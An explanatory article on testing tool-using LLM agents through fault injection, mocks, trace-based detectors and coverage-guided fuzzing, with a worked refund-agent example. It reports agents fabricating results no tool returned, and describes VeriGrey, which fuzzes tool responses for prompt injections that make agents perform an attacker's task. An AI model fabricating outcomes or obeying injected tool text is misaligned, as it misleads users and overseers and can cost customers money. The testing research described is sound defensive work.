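# Testing LLM agents with simulated tool failures and trace-based failure detection

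## How a tool-using agent runs and how its robustness is tested

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads their responses and decides what to do next. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a database query, a web search or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and diagnose faults in computer systems. Tools sometimes time out, return errors or return outdated or wrong data, and an agent that works well when its tools work may then pay a customer twice or report work that it never did. Testers therefore make tools fail on purpose and examine how the agent behaves. Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way, but some of the assumptions behind their methods don't hold for systems built around a language model.

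### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it, called the harness, carries out actions such as opening a database or moving money. OpenAI's *function calling* guide divides the process into five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the corresponding code, then sends the output back to the model in a second request. The model replies with a final response or with more tool calls, which repeat the cycle. Programmers of ordinary software fix the order of operations in advance, but *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an agent, the interaction between model and harness determines that order during the run.

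The tool's output normally goes back to the model as a string, which OpenAI lets the developer format as structured data, an error code or plain text. An error message and a customer's order record therefore reach the model the same way. This helps testers, because by controlling the string they control everything the model learns about the tool.

For example, an online shop might have a refund agent with three tools, which look up an order, check the refund policy and issue a refund. On 15 March a customer writes that the kettle in order 1042 arrived broken and asks for a refund. In a normal run the agent makes three tool calls.

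| Tool | Arguments | Tool response |
|---|---|---|
| look_up_order | order 1042 | kettle, €40, delivered 3 March, refunds: none, record as of 15 March |
| check_policy | damaged goods, 12 days after delivery | full refund allowed within 30 days |
| issue_refund | order 1042, €40 | confirmed, refund no. 77 |

The agent then tells the customer that €40 is on its way. The customer's message, the calls with their arguments and responses, and this final answer make up the trace, the ordered record of the run, which many papers call a "trajectory". Traces give testers more information than final answers do, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* page recommends them for finding out why an agent succeeds or fails. But a trace records only what passed through the agent, so Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, the state of the environment when the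 run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. For the refund agent, testers can check the outcome in the shop's payment ledger.

### Two faulted runs

Suppose the third call returns only "request timed out". This is an explicit failure, meaning that the tool's output shows that something went wrong. The agent still cannot tell whether the money moved, because the payment service may have paid before the response was lost. Calling issue_refund again may bring the total to €80. The agent may also be wrong if it reports that the refund is on its way or that it failed. It is safer to look up the order again and check whether a refund now appears.

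In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how a harness handles responses that disappear or arrive late after a change has taken effect. Xu built a small test system in which agents change records such as support tickets. Idempotency is a common safeguard in which each request carries an identifier and the receiving system ignores a second request with the same one. The version with every safeguard repeated no changes in 100 trials, while a simpler version repeated changes in 66 of 100. In a related test, the process crashed just after the change, and Xu switched off the step that checks the outcome with the receiving system. No duplicates appeared, but the harness could not establish the outcome in any of 100 cases. A retry without duplicates can therefore still leave the agent unable to tell the customer what happened. The tests replayed stored model outputs, so the figures describe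 harness code and not how a model would react. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

Users have reported other failures in working agents. Chen and colleagues collected 255 bug reports from the command-line agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the agent-building frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. In one Codex report, a command timed out and the harness killed the main process, but a child process kept the output channel open and the agent stayed in its "working" state. In a Gemini-CLI report, an editing tool could not find the text that the agent wanted to replace, so the agent repeatedly reread the file and tried much the same edit. The collection contains 9 such hangs and 33 such retry loops. Another Codex report shows fabrication, in which an agent asserts a result that no tool returned. The agent described a series of checks in a browser's developer tools, but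 the harness had no record of those calls. The refund agent would be fabricating if it responded to the timeout with an invented refund number. These counts do not show how often agents fail after a tool fault, because Chen and colleagues selected bugs that depend on a particular model output, whether or not a tool had failed.

In the second faulted run, all three calls succeed. A staff member refunded the kettle by phone on 14 March, but look_up_order reads a copy of the record from 13 March, so its response has the usual fields but lists no refunds. The agent checks the policy, refunds another €40, which the payment service in this example allows, and accurately tells the customer what its tools returned. This is a silent failure, in which the response looks normal but is stale, partial or wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls such failures "quiet" and overt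 ones "loud", and also gives a stale cache as an example. *RITE* (2026), a study of silent tool errors in e-commerce agents, includes staleness among its error types and adopts a criterion from earlier research that an output can match the declared format and still be wrong without raising an error.

The date on the record is the only sign of the fault. An agent that compares it with today's date can ask for a fresh copy or pass the case to a person. If the response had no date, nothing in the run would reveal the fault, and it would be hard to hold the agent responsible. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) recommends examining the whole chain of agent, wrapper code, programming interface and tool. If the wrapper removed the date to save space, for example, the agent could no longer detect the fault, even though the database and the model had not changed.

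### What counts as robust behaviour

An agent is behaviourally robust if it behaves acceptably when inputs or tool responses are abnormal. It can do this by retrying, using another tool, or reporting that it cannot do the task. The right choice depends partly on how long the fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which examines agents connected to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), distinguishes permanent faults, which recur until someone repairs them, from transient faults, which clear by themselves, and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. Retrying may get past a transient timeout but not a permanent one. The choice also depends on the tool. Repeating look_up_order does little harm, but repeating issue_refund may pay out another €40.

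An honest report of failure belongs on the list even though the customer gets no refund. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) explains that someone downstream can recover from a plain statement that data is unavailable, but not from a fabrication that nobody notices. However, an agent that reports failure too readily, by giving up at the first timeout or treating every unusual record as a fault, is of little use to the shop.

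Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn part of this into a number. They run a set of tasks with working tools, run it again with injected faults, and divide the second success rate by the first, with a cap at 1:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1)

Here Acc_0 is the success rate with working tools and Acc_fault is the rate under faults. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% under faults scores 0.75. The team injected interface, authentication and tool-calling faults with a probability of 0.2 and tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most scored near the maximum, which is encouraging for these faults, but the team cautions that they are only a subset of what agents meet in practice. The ratio also counts only completed tasks, so an agent that fails to issue a refund lowers the score by the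 same amount whether it reports that the payment service is down or invents a confirmation.

### The parts of a test and where they come from

A robustness test needs an input, a source of tool responses and a failure detector. The input is the customer's message and any other starting state, such as the contents of the order database. The responses may come from a substitute or from the real tool, either unchanged or altered before they reach the agent. Some real services return abnormal responses on their own. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that runs agents against production servers with real rate limits and mismatched data formats. The failure detector, which software testers call an oracle, is the rule, model or ground-truth check that determines whether the run failed. *SSCBench* (2026) describes a typical fault-injection test in which the tester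 chooses a task and an agent, intervenes at one tool interaction, records the trace and derives an outcome from it.

The failure detector needs to be designed as carefully as the injected fault. Anthropic's guide sketches a test for a refund agent. The test checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, checks the trace for an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation, and uses a language model to grade the tone. It would catch a missing refund, but unless it also counts the payments, it could pass a run in which the agent paid €40 twice, because the ticket is resolved, a refund exists and each payment is under the limit.

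Testers can generate inputs by fuzzing, in which a program produces large numbers of random, malformed or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes or other misbehaviour. A fuzzer might send the refund agent an order number with a letter in it, two orders in one message or a request for a negative amount. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) mentions early fuzzers for agents, including ToolFuzz, which tests single tools, and ChainFuzzer, which tests workflows that join several. Researchers have also begun to test agents with coverage-guided fuzzers, which keep the inputs that trigger new behaviour and alter them further.

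Coverage is the share of a defined set of behaviours that the tests have exercised. For ordinary programs, the set usually consists of the code's statements or the branches at each decision. If no test makes the payment service time out, the harness's timeout branch shows up as uncovered. Code coverage reveals much less about the model, because a few runs may reach every line of a small harness while leaving most possible call sequences untried. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and suggest measuring coverage over tool-use patterns and traces.

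A mock is a substitute that has the same interface as the component it replaces and returns responses the tester fixes in advance. A mock of look_up_order can return the record from 13 March every time, so nobody has to make a real cache go stale. A language model can also simulate the tool, as in ToolEmu, an emulated environment for assessing the risks of agents. A defect in a mock can be mistaken for a failure of the agent. If the mock always returns "refunds: none", even after a refund, then an agent that sensibly looks the order up again after a timeout will conclude that no money moved and issue a second refund.

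Fault injection means deliberately making a component fail or return altered output to see how the system reacts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents and traces its use on live services to Netflix's Simian Army, which gave rise to chaos engineering. In agent tests, the injector can sit between the agent and the tool. The payment service then completes the payment, but the agent receives "request timed out" and, as in the first faulted run, can't tell whether the payment went through. Few developers seem to test for such events. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those dealt with security.

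### Why agents are harder to test

An ordinary software test compares the output for a fixed input with an expected output, but an agent can run differently each time it gets the same input. Kraishan ran six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 24 multi-step tasks and compared pairs of runs in which no fault occurred. Only 63.3% of the pairs ended in the same state. A tester who ran each task once with working tools and once with a timeout would therefore expect more than a third of the pairs to end differently even if the timeout had no effect. The models are older than the current frontier, but whatever the exact figure, testers need repeated runs with real, working tools as a baseline.

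Kraishan set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, to 1.0. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed it, ran every task five times and still found low consistency between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and changing server load. Anthropic's guide proposes two measures for repeated runs: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. If the refund agent handles a timeout correctly 75% of the time, and the attempts are independent, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. The shop should care about pass^3, since each attempt handles a different customer's money.

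Agents also have no single correct output to compare against. Huo and colleagues describe their correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued". The refund agent may check the policy before it looks up the order, word its answer in many ways, and respond to a timeout by retrying the lookup or handing the case to a person. A detector that accepts only one fixed sequence rejects good runs, but one that is too loose misses bad runs. Anthropic reports that a good run was rejected in a flight-booking benchmark, where its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution but failed the test as written.

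### Structural testing at BMW and AWS

In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) show how developers can work around part of this. The team, from the carmaker BMW and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), observes that developers mostly test agents from the outside, as a user would. Such tests are slow and hard to automate, and they do little to help developers find the cause of a failure. Structural testing examines the agent's components and how they interact.

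The method starts from traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, a framework for recording what distributed software does. Each user input and the agent's response to it form one trace. The trace contains a "span" for every significant operation, such as a memory access, a model invocation or a tool call, with a name, start time, end time and details. A shared identifier links the traces of a longer conversation. Tests then apply assertions, which are conditions that stop the test with an error if they don't hold. In one example, a customer gives a new phone number, and the test asserts that the agent called the update tool with that number. The test doesn't check the wording of the reply, so it also works when the customer writes in another language.

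Mocks make the runs repeatable, and in these tests they often replace the language model itself. In a test of an assistant for drivers, the developers script the model's first outputs: a greeting, a call for the vehicle's status, a call for the customer's data and a report that all is well. Then they switch to the real model. The script brings every run to the same point, and only the steps after it vary. The customer then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the assertions check that the agent listed the available appointments and booked one with the right identifier and reason.

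Kohl and colleagues also mock tool responses to test a second agent, which helps engineers find the causes of cloud failures. Reproducing each failure in a real account would take a long time, so the developers have the mocked tools return evidence of a chosen fault, such as a deleted network rule, and check whether the agent identifies it. They first test single components, which takes few resources, then interactions, and finally the whole agent, stopping at the first layer that fails.

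There is little evidence for the method. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers find causes faster and test more often, but give no count of defects found or hours saved, and say a large quantitative study is still needed. Tests of their driver assistant covered 96% of 136 code statements, but this figure measures coverage of the Python files, not the model's choices. Replacing the model with scripted responses makes a test deterministic, but the test then cannot show how the model reacts to a fault.

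For the refund agent, a tester could replace the third response with a timeout, keep the real model and assert that the agent looks up the order before any second refund. A tester who plants the stale record can also assert that no refund follows. The stale record is harder to detect in production, where BMW's developers also use traces, because nobody knows in advance that the record is stale and the trace would show the same calls, in the same order and for the same amount, as a normal run.

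## How FLARE derives tests from an agent system's source code

BMW's developers write their scripts and assertions by hand, so their tests cover only situations that somebody has thought of. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that derives both the tests and the failure detectors from an application's source code. FLARE tests multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different jobs pass messages to one another. The researchers observe that developers of such systems tend to write one or two test cases for the main function, which leaves most of the agents' possible behaviour untested.

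The FLARE paper's main example is ShortsMaker, an open-source application that turns a user's description into a short video. A script writer writes the text, a voice actor produces the sound, and a graphic designer creates the images. A director then assembles the video and ends the run.

### Reading the agent definitions

Information about what each agent should do sits in prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files, and most of it is free text. FLARE passes the code to a language model, which the team calls the Specification Agent, together with an explanation of AutoGen, the Microsoft framework on which all the tested applications run. Without this explanation, the model might misread rules that are specific to the framework. It works out what AutoGen's parameters mean, collects each agent's prompt and tools and the rules for speaking and stopping, and combines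 them into a specification with four parts:

- **Agent relationships:** the order in which agents may speak, and which agents need the output of others.
- **Termination:** how the run should end.
- **Tasks:** the inputs, outputs and responsibilities of each agent.
- **Tool calls:** which agent uses which tool, and with what parameters.

In the specification for ShortsMaker, the director must call an external service to make the video once the sound and images exist, and must end the run only after that call has succeeded.

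A specification of this kind can expose contradictions in the code, such as a prompt that requires an action the configuration forbids, but it can't reveal that the developer asked for the wrong thing. If the refund agent's prompt allowed refunds for 60 days and the shop's real limit were 30, FLARE would treat a refund on day 45 as correct.

### Listing the possible behaviours

FLARE measures coverage against two lists of behaviours, which another model component, the Space Agent, draws up from the same code.

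One list contains what each agent can do by itself. The Space Agent splits the prompts and tool descriptions into the smallest separate tasks, then adds three kinds of misbehaviour: three turns in a row without valid output, fruitless exchanges after the run should have ended, and output that drifts outside the agent's job. The other list contains every legal path, meaning every order in which the agents may validly act. ShortsMaker has a fixed speaking order and therefore one legal path, which runs from script writer to voice actor, graphic designer, director and termination. If its agents could speak freely, there would be two, because the voice actor and the graphic designer could swap places. FLARE's two coverage measures are shares of these lists:

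intra-agent coverage = behaviours observed / behaviours listed

inter-agent coverage = legal paths observed / legal paths listed

A language model decides which listed behaviour a passage of the log matches. For paths, FLARE first compares the order of speakers. If the order doesn't match, it merges consecutive messages, folds nested tool calls into the caller's turn, lets independent steps swap places, and tries again. Since the first list includes misbehaviour, an application that never misbehaves can't reach 100% intra-agent coverage. Hui and colleagues also report this coverage without the three anomalies.

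### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts from a pool of seeds, the inputs that it will alter. A FLARE seed has three parts, which are the user's task description, the agents' model settings and their initial order. The loop works as follows:

1. Ask a language model to write task descriptions from the application's documentation, and add one empty input. Give each the default model settings and agent order, and give all seeds the same weight.
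2. Draw a seed at random, favouring those with higher weights.
3. Make one variant of it. Pick an agent and change its temperature, its model family, both or neither. If the agents can speak in a free order, the variant may also start from a different order.
4. Run the application on the variant and record the log.
5. Compare the log with the two lists and add any new behaviour or path to the running total.
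6. If either coverage figure has risen, raise the weights of the seed and of the kind of change by a fixed step. Otherwise lower them. Upper and lower limits keep any weight from dominating or vanishing.
7. Return to step 2 until time runs out, then judge the logs.

The paper's introduction lists user input among the things FLARE mutates, but the detailed method keeps the task description fixed after step 1. A different request would have a different correct result, and the specification might no longer apply. FLARE therefore explores mainly by changing the agents. Some failures are hard to interpret as a result, because a failure that appears only after FLARE swaps an agent's model may never occur in the version people use. Hui and colleagues do not report how many of the failures they found are of this kind.

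FLARE also does not alter tool responses. A tool fails in these tests only if it breaks on its own or an agent misuses it, so FLARE would not deliberately produce the timeout or the stale record from the refund example.

### From log to failure report

FLARE keeps two records of each run. It measures coverage on the full log, which includes every message, reasoning step and tool call. It detects failures from a much shorter record, which contains the order of speakers, the tool calls and their outputs, and excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each agent's text. The shorter record may omit evidence. For example, an invented refund number in a long reply could fall between the excerpts.

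A model component called the Failure Agent compares the shorter record with the specification. It reports a task failure if an agent produces wrong or malformed output, exceeds its role or refuses to do its job. It reports a tool failure if a call breaks the rules for that tool or its parameters, a relationship failure if agents act in the wrong order, and a termination failure if the run stops too early or continues when it should have stopped. A Judge Agent checks these findings, and the two agents exchange messages until they agree or reach the round limit.

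ShortsMaker's most serious failure involves all of these stages. The run begins with a user's description of a video. The speaking order is fixed, so FLARE changes only model settings. After the first three agents do their work, the director calls the external service and obtains the video. The specification requires the director to end the run at this point, but the configuration does not let one agent speak twice in a row, and the director gets trapped in a loop. The log of such a run contains a finished video in the tool record, further turns after it, and a flag for a timeout or a circular dialogue. The run therefore counts as a termination failure, and the results list one such failure for ShortsMaker.

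The cause is a setting, so improving the director's prompt would not fix the failure. Developers can easily overlook such a rule. Microsoft's *autogen agentchat.teams* documentation shows that repeated turns are off by default in one type of AutoGen group chat, where a model picks the next speaker. FLARE's tests also achieved full inter-agent coverage of ShortsMaker, so a system can score perfectly on that measure and still have a serious failure.

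### Coverage, failures and false alarms

The team tested 15 of the most popular AutoGen applications on GitHub and one official example. They compared FLARE with three other fuzzers. LLM-Fuzzer, built to get harmful output from models, rewords user requests. PythonFuzz randomly changes the bytes of an input, and Frelatage uses dictionaries and type information to produce more plausible inputs.

| Measure | FLARE | Best result among the other fuzzers |
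|---|---|---|
| Code statements covered | 94.2% | 87.0% |
| Code branches covered | 81.7% | 76.8% |
| Inter-agent coverage | 96.9% | 87.4% |
| Intra-agent coverage | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Crashes | 5 | 6 |
| Other reported failures | 56 | 0 |

The abstract gives 91.1% for intra-agent coverage, but either way the advantage is about one percentage point. Without the three anomalies, FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both reach 100%. Hui and colleagues say this is because current applications are simple, and many agents have a single task that they perform in any ordinary run.

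Of the 56 failures that were not crashes, 25 concerned tasks, 16 tools, 11 termination and 4 the order of speakers. In one task failure, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome processed data for Milan. In 7 of the tool failures, a tool broke during execution and the system could not recover. In 5 others an agent omitted a necessary call, and in the remaining 4 it passed arguments that did not fit the tool. In one of the 7, an agent wrote a script that required a nonexistent software package. The script failed, the agent that ran it crashed, and the application had no fallback.

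The contrast between 56 and 0 is less informative than it looks because the other fuzzers detect only crashes. They could not have reported the Milan error even if their inputs had triggered it. It would be fairer to apply FLARE's failure detector to the logs from all four tools.

It is also unclear how many of the 56 failures are real. Hui and colleagues checked the specifications by hand and found 61 of the 64 parts correct (16 applications with four parts each), but they report no similar check of the failures and no false-alarm rate. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats validating failure detectors as part of testing. The Judge Agent offers limited protection because it works from the same specification and log as the Failure Agent. If the specification is wrong, the Failure Agent may report a failure that never happened, and the Judge Agent may confirm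 it.

The number of failures FLARE reports also depends on the model. The main results used GPT-4.1. With Gemini 3 Pro, FLARE reported 67 failures besides crashes, although inter-agent coverage fell to 90.6%. Hui and colleagues attribute the increase in failures to Gemini's better comprehension, which is plausible, but without a manual check it could also include false alarms. Both models are older than the current frontier models.

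The applications are small, at 80 to 550 lines of code, which makes high code coverage easier to reach. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the developers' own tests in ten widely used agent systems with roughly 13,000 to 851,000 lines. In harness code that depends on a model's output, such as the code that interprets a tool call, the tests on average ran 44% of the lines and caught 34% of the small faults planted there. These figures cannot be compared directly with FLARE's because they describe human-written tests, but they suggest how much harder large systems are to cover.

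### Four criteria for the declared structure

In FLARE, a language model lists the behaviours and then decides which of them a run has shown, so its errors can affect both the number of behaviours listed and the number counted as covered. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, build the list with ordinary code instead. Their program loads an application written with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and extracts its agents, tools and handovers. It arranges them in a graph whose edges show which tools each agent may call, which it must not call, and which other agents it may hand the conversation to.

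Every agent or edge that the tests should exercise is an obligation. For a test suite X and a set of obligations O, coverage is

Cov(X, O) = (obligations in O that at least one test in X demonstrates) / (all obligations in O)

An empty set counts as fully covered. Each of the four criteria applies this formula to a different set. The example here is an airline's customer-service system, in which a triage agent passes customers to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. Each of these two agents has one tool.

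| Criterion | What the tests must show | Obligations in the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable agents | Every agent that the conversation can reach from the starting agent takes part | 3 |
| Allowed tool edges | Every agent calls every tool that it may use | 2 |
| Restricted tool edges | The trace records what happens at every forbidden pairing of agent and tool | 4 |
| Delegation edges | Every declared handover takes place | 4 |

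The system therefore has 13 obligations. To meet a restricted-edge obligation, a test must prompt the agent to make the forbidden call, and the trace must then contain a refusal, a redirection, a blocked call or similar evidence. For example, a test might ask the triage agent to change a seat immediately. A run without a forbidden call is not enough, because the test may never have prompted one. If the application does not declare a pairing as either allowed or forbidden, that pairing creates no obligation.

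For each obligation, a language model writes a test in the form of a customer's message that doesn't name the agent or tool concerned. The program runs the message and checks the trace for the required event. If the event is missing, the program gives the model an account of what happened and the model writes another message, up to five in total. In one application, an assistant was supposed to pass Spanish-speaking users to a Spanish-language agent, but it answered the first three messages itself. The fourth message asked it to reply in Spanish or connect the user with someone who could, and the assistant handed the user over.

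Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried this on ten applications with mocked tools, using GPT-4.1 mini both to write the messages and to run the agents. The tests demonstrated 45 of 65 allowed tool edges and 31 of 41 delegation edges. The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the lower figures fit the paper's total of 403 obligations. In four of the applications, the tests covered all seven allowed edges to tools at most one handover away from the starting agent. Tools two handovers away were harder to reach. Many other misses came from one application where the extraction program had listed handovers as tools that the test environment could not call, so those misses are weak evidence about the agents.

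For restricted edges, the experiment counted only attempts to make the forbidden call, and found 23 among 248 edges. A high count is a bad result, but a zero may mean either that the agent respects the limit or that the messages were not tempting enough. The airline system scored 0 of 4, although its triage agent tried to use the question-answering tool, which is also forbidden to it, during a test aimed at the seat-booking agent. The experiment did not count this attempt because the test was targeting a different call, even though the coverage formula accepts evidence from any test in the suite.

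The same tests can run with faulty tools. In the airline system, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made each tool return first an error and then malformed data. The agent passed if it called the tool, did not crash, gave a substantial reply and did not show the customer the raw error marker. It passed all four tests, but with malformed data it sometimes made up a plausible answer from the garbled response. The failure detector did not flag these answers because it did not check whether they were true. All these results come from single runs, so they do not show how much the figures would vary between runs.

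### A worked coverage calculation

The refund agent can illustrate how much a coverage figure depends on what testers count. Suppose it has a fourth tool, hand_to_person, which passes a case to a member of staff. With four tools, there are 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of consecutive calls, including pairs in which the agent calls the same tool twice. A small test suite contains four runs:

- **Run A:** the agent looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the refund.
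- **Run B:** the same calls, but the refund times out and the agent looks up the order again.
- **Run C:** the agent looks up the order, finds that the 30 days have passed and hands the case to a person.
- **Run D:** the first lookup times out, the agent repeats it and then continues as in run A.

Each row of the next table gives a call, and each column the call that comes directly after it.

| | look_up_order | check_policy | issue_refund | hand_to_person |
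|---|---|---|---|---|
| **look_up_order** | D | A, B, C, D | | |
| **check_policy** | | | A, B, D | C |
| **issue_refund** | B | | | |
| **hand_to_person** | | | | |

Five of the 16 cells contain a run, so the suite covers about 31% of the pairs. The same suite scores 100% on the tool coverage defined in *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents over repeated runs, because that measure requires only that each tool appear at least once.

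Some empty cells matter more than others. A run in which the refund times out and the agent hands the case to a person would be a useful addition. If the agent instead issued the refund again after the timeout, coverage would rise to 6/16, or 38%, but the shop might have paid €80. Testers should therefore not expect a suite for a well-behaved agent to fill the whole table. Kahani and Bagherzadeh avoid part of this problem by counting allowed and restricted edges separately, although their edges connect agents to tools and do not record the order of calls.

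Pairs also say little about longer sequences. Run A and run D both end with a policy check followed by a refund, and that pair would look the same if the agent had never looked up the order. With sequences of three calls, there are already 64 possibilities. For complete paths, the total is usually unknown, and *AgentAssay* estimates it with a formula from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

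estimated number of paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths observed, f₁ the number observed exactly once and f₂ the number observed exactly twice. If eight runs followed six paths, four of them once and two twice, the estimate would be 6 + 16/4 = 10 and path coverage would be 60%. The four runs above all follow different paths, so f₂ is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

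A cell filled once counts as much as one filled a hundred times. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit that simulates users, collects the same kind of table but calculates its entropy, which measures how evenly the next calls are spread. Entropy distinguishes a suite that keeps repeating one route from a more varied one.

None of these figures accounts for argument values. Run A fills the same cells whether the agent refunds €40 or €400, and whether it uses order 1042 or another customer's order. *AgentAssay* adds a separate boundary measure for this, which checks whether tests have called each tool with values at or near the limits of its parameters, such as zero or the largest permitted refund. *One Step at a Time* (2026) measures how many of the tools named in a procedure an agent calls, and notes that its score ignores arguments, call order and what the tools return.

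Tool responses matter most for the refund agent's two faulted runs. Run B fills a new cell because the timeout changes what the agent does next. The run with the stale record, in which the customer receives a second €40, adds nothing to the coverage figure because its calls are the same as in run A.

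## Which coverage signals lead to failures

A fuzzer needs a rule for choosing which inputs to alter further. It could use the table of tool pairs from the refund example and keep an input only if its run fills an empty cell. It would then discard the input from the stale-record run, which fills no new cell. The failure detector might still catch the second payment, but the fuzzer would not look for similar cases. Every coverage signal has this limitation, because it can only distinguish runs that differ in something the tester records. Researchers have tried tool sequences, retrieved memories and environment states as signals, and one team selects inputs before running them.

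### New sequences of tool calls

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, describe a fuzzer for agent security. It looks for text that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task when the text reaches the agent through a tool response. An agent may run the same harness code whether it reads a file or overwrites one, so VeriGrey records the sequence of tool calls instead of code coverage and uses it as follows:

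1. Wrap every tool in logging code that records the tool's name and arguments, then passes the call on unchanged.
2. Run the agent and compare the recorded sequence with all earlier ones.
3. If the attack succeeded, save the input as a finding. If it failed but the sequence is new, add the input to the pool for further changes.
4. When VeriGrey picks that input from the pool, make one variant if its run called a new tool, another if it contained a new transition between tools, and another if the whole sequence was new.

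A language model writes one to three variants of each input that enters the pool this way. Its prompt includes the tool calls from the failed attempt.

Suppose runs A to D of the refund example have already taken place, and leave the calls' arguments aside. In a fifth run, the refund times out, and the agent looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the refund again. The first payment never went through, so the customer receives the right amount and the detector finds no failure. Every pair of consecutive calls in this run is already in the table, so pair coverage does not change, but the full sequence is new, so the input gets one variant. In a sixth run, the agent responds to the timeout by handing the case to a person. Both the sequence and this transition are new, so the input gets two variants. The fifth run's input is more promising, because a small change could lead to a double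 payment, but it gets fewer variants because VeriGrey's rule rewards novelty and does not measure danger.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools for office work, messaging, travel and banking. They ran a campaign of at most 100 agent runs for each of the benchmark's 97 user tasks. Each campaign included an average of 8.7 attacker's tasks, and the score is the share of these that the agent completed at least once. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey scored 70.7%, compared with 37.7% for a fuzzer that ignored tool calls and kept every input. The gains were smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash (10.6 percentage points) and Qwen-3 235B (14.1 points).

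The coverage signal accounts for only about a third of the 33-point gain with GPT-4.1, because the two fuzzers also alter their inputs differently. When Zhang and colleagues switched off only the feedback from tool calls, the score fell from 70.7% to 59.6%. The loss was largest on the tasks that AgentDojo rates as hard, where the score fell from 43.3% to 21.6%, compared with a fall from 88.1% to 79.1% on easy tasks. The team suggests that hard tasks take more steps, so a rule that favours new and longer sequences moves the search closer to them. This is plausible, but the team ran this comparison only with GPT-4.1, which is older than the current frontier models.

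The signal is also noisy. The log includes arguments, so an agent that words an email slightly differently could produce a "new" sequence while doing the same thing. Rerunning the same input can also produce a new sequence, since agents vary from run to run.

### Branches from saved states

VeriGrey runs each task from the beginning every time. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) point out that this wastes effort when testing customer-service agents, because their conversations tend to open with similar login steps and routine questions. Their tool, DIVERT, saves the state of a conversation and branches from it.

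A language model plays the customer. Before each customer message, DIVERT takes a snapshot of the conversation, the agent's state, the tools' database, the simulated customer's state and the random seed. After a complete run, a language model reads the trace and picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. It then writes three alternatives that should keep the customer's goal. DIVERT chooses the one least similar in meaning to the original, restores the snapshot taken before that message and continues from there. Later branches can also start from the new run.

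In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight but has no proof of insurance. The agent follows the airline's policy and passes the case on without cancelling. In the branch, the customer gives an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the booking even though the airline's record shows no insurance.

DIVERT keeps every branch without checking whether the run did anything new, and relies on the wording of the customer's message to produce variety. In 1,200 continuations, the replies least like the original message led to the most different conversations, with an average similarity of 0.74 to the original continuation, compared with 0.85 for the replies most like it.

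The saving in tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for, comes from the shared opening. In the airline tests, the agent generated an average of 4,069 tokens per full conversation and 3,273 per conversation with DIVERT, a reduction of 19.6%. The simulated customer and the rest of the test system needed 564 fewer tokens. Choosing the message cost 103 tokens and writing three alternatives cost 326, so the net saving per branch was

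796 + 564 − 103 − 326 ≈ 930 tokens,

or about 16% of a full conversation. The real overhead is probably higher. The model that chooses the message has to read the entire conversation, and 103 tokens can hardly include more than its output.

Nakash and colleagues compared the methods at 12 runs per task on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. GPT-OSS-120B played both the agent and the customer. The next table shows averages over the three domains, which have an average of about 93 tasks.

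| Method | Failed runs per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full conversations and 4 branches, with no special customer replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with replies written to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, choosing the least similar of three replies | 16.2 | 81 |

The full method found 19% more failed runs per token than full conversations did, but it found failures in only 4% more tasks. More than half of the gain per token came from branching alone, which uses fewer tokens per run. Branching alone exposed failures in fewer tasks than full conversations did, but the new replies made up for that loss and exposed failures in a few more.

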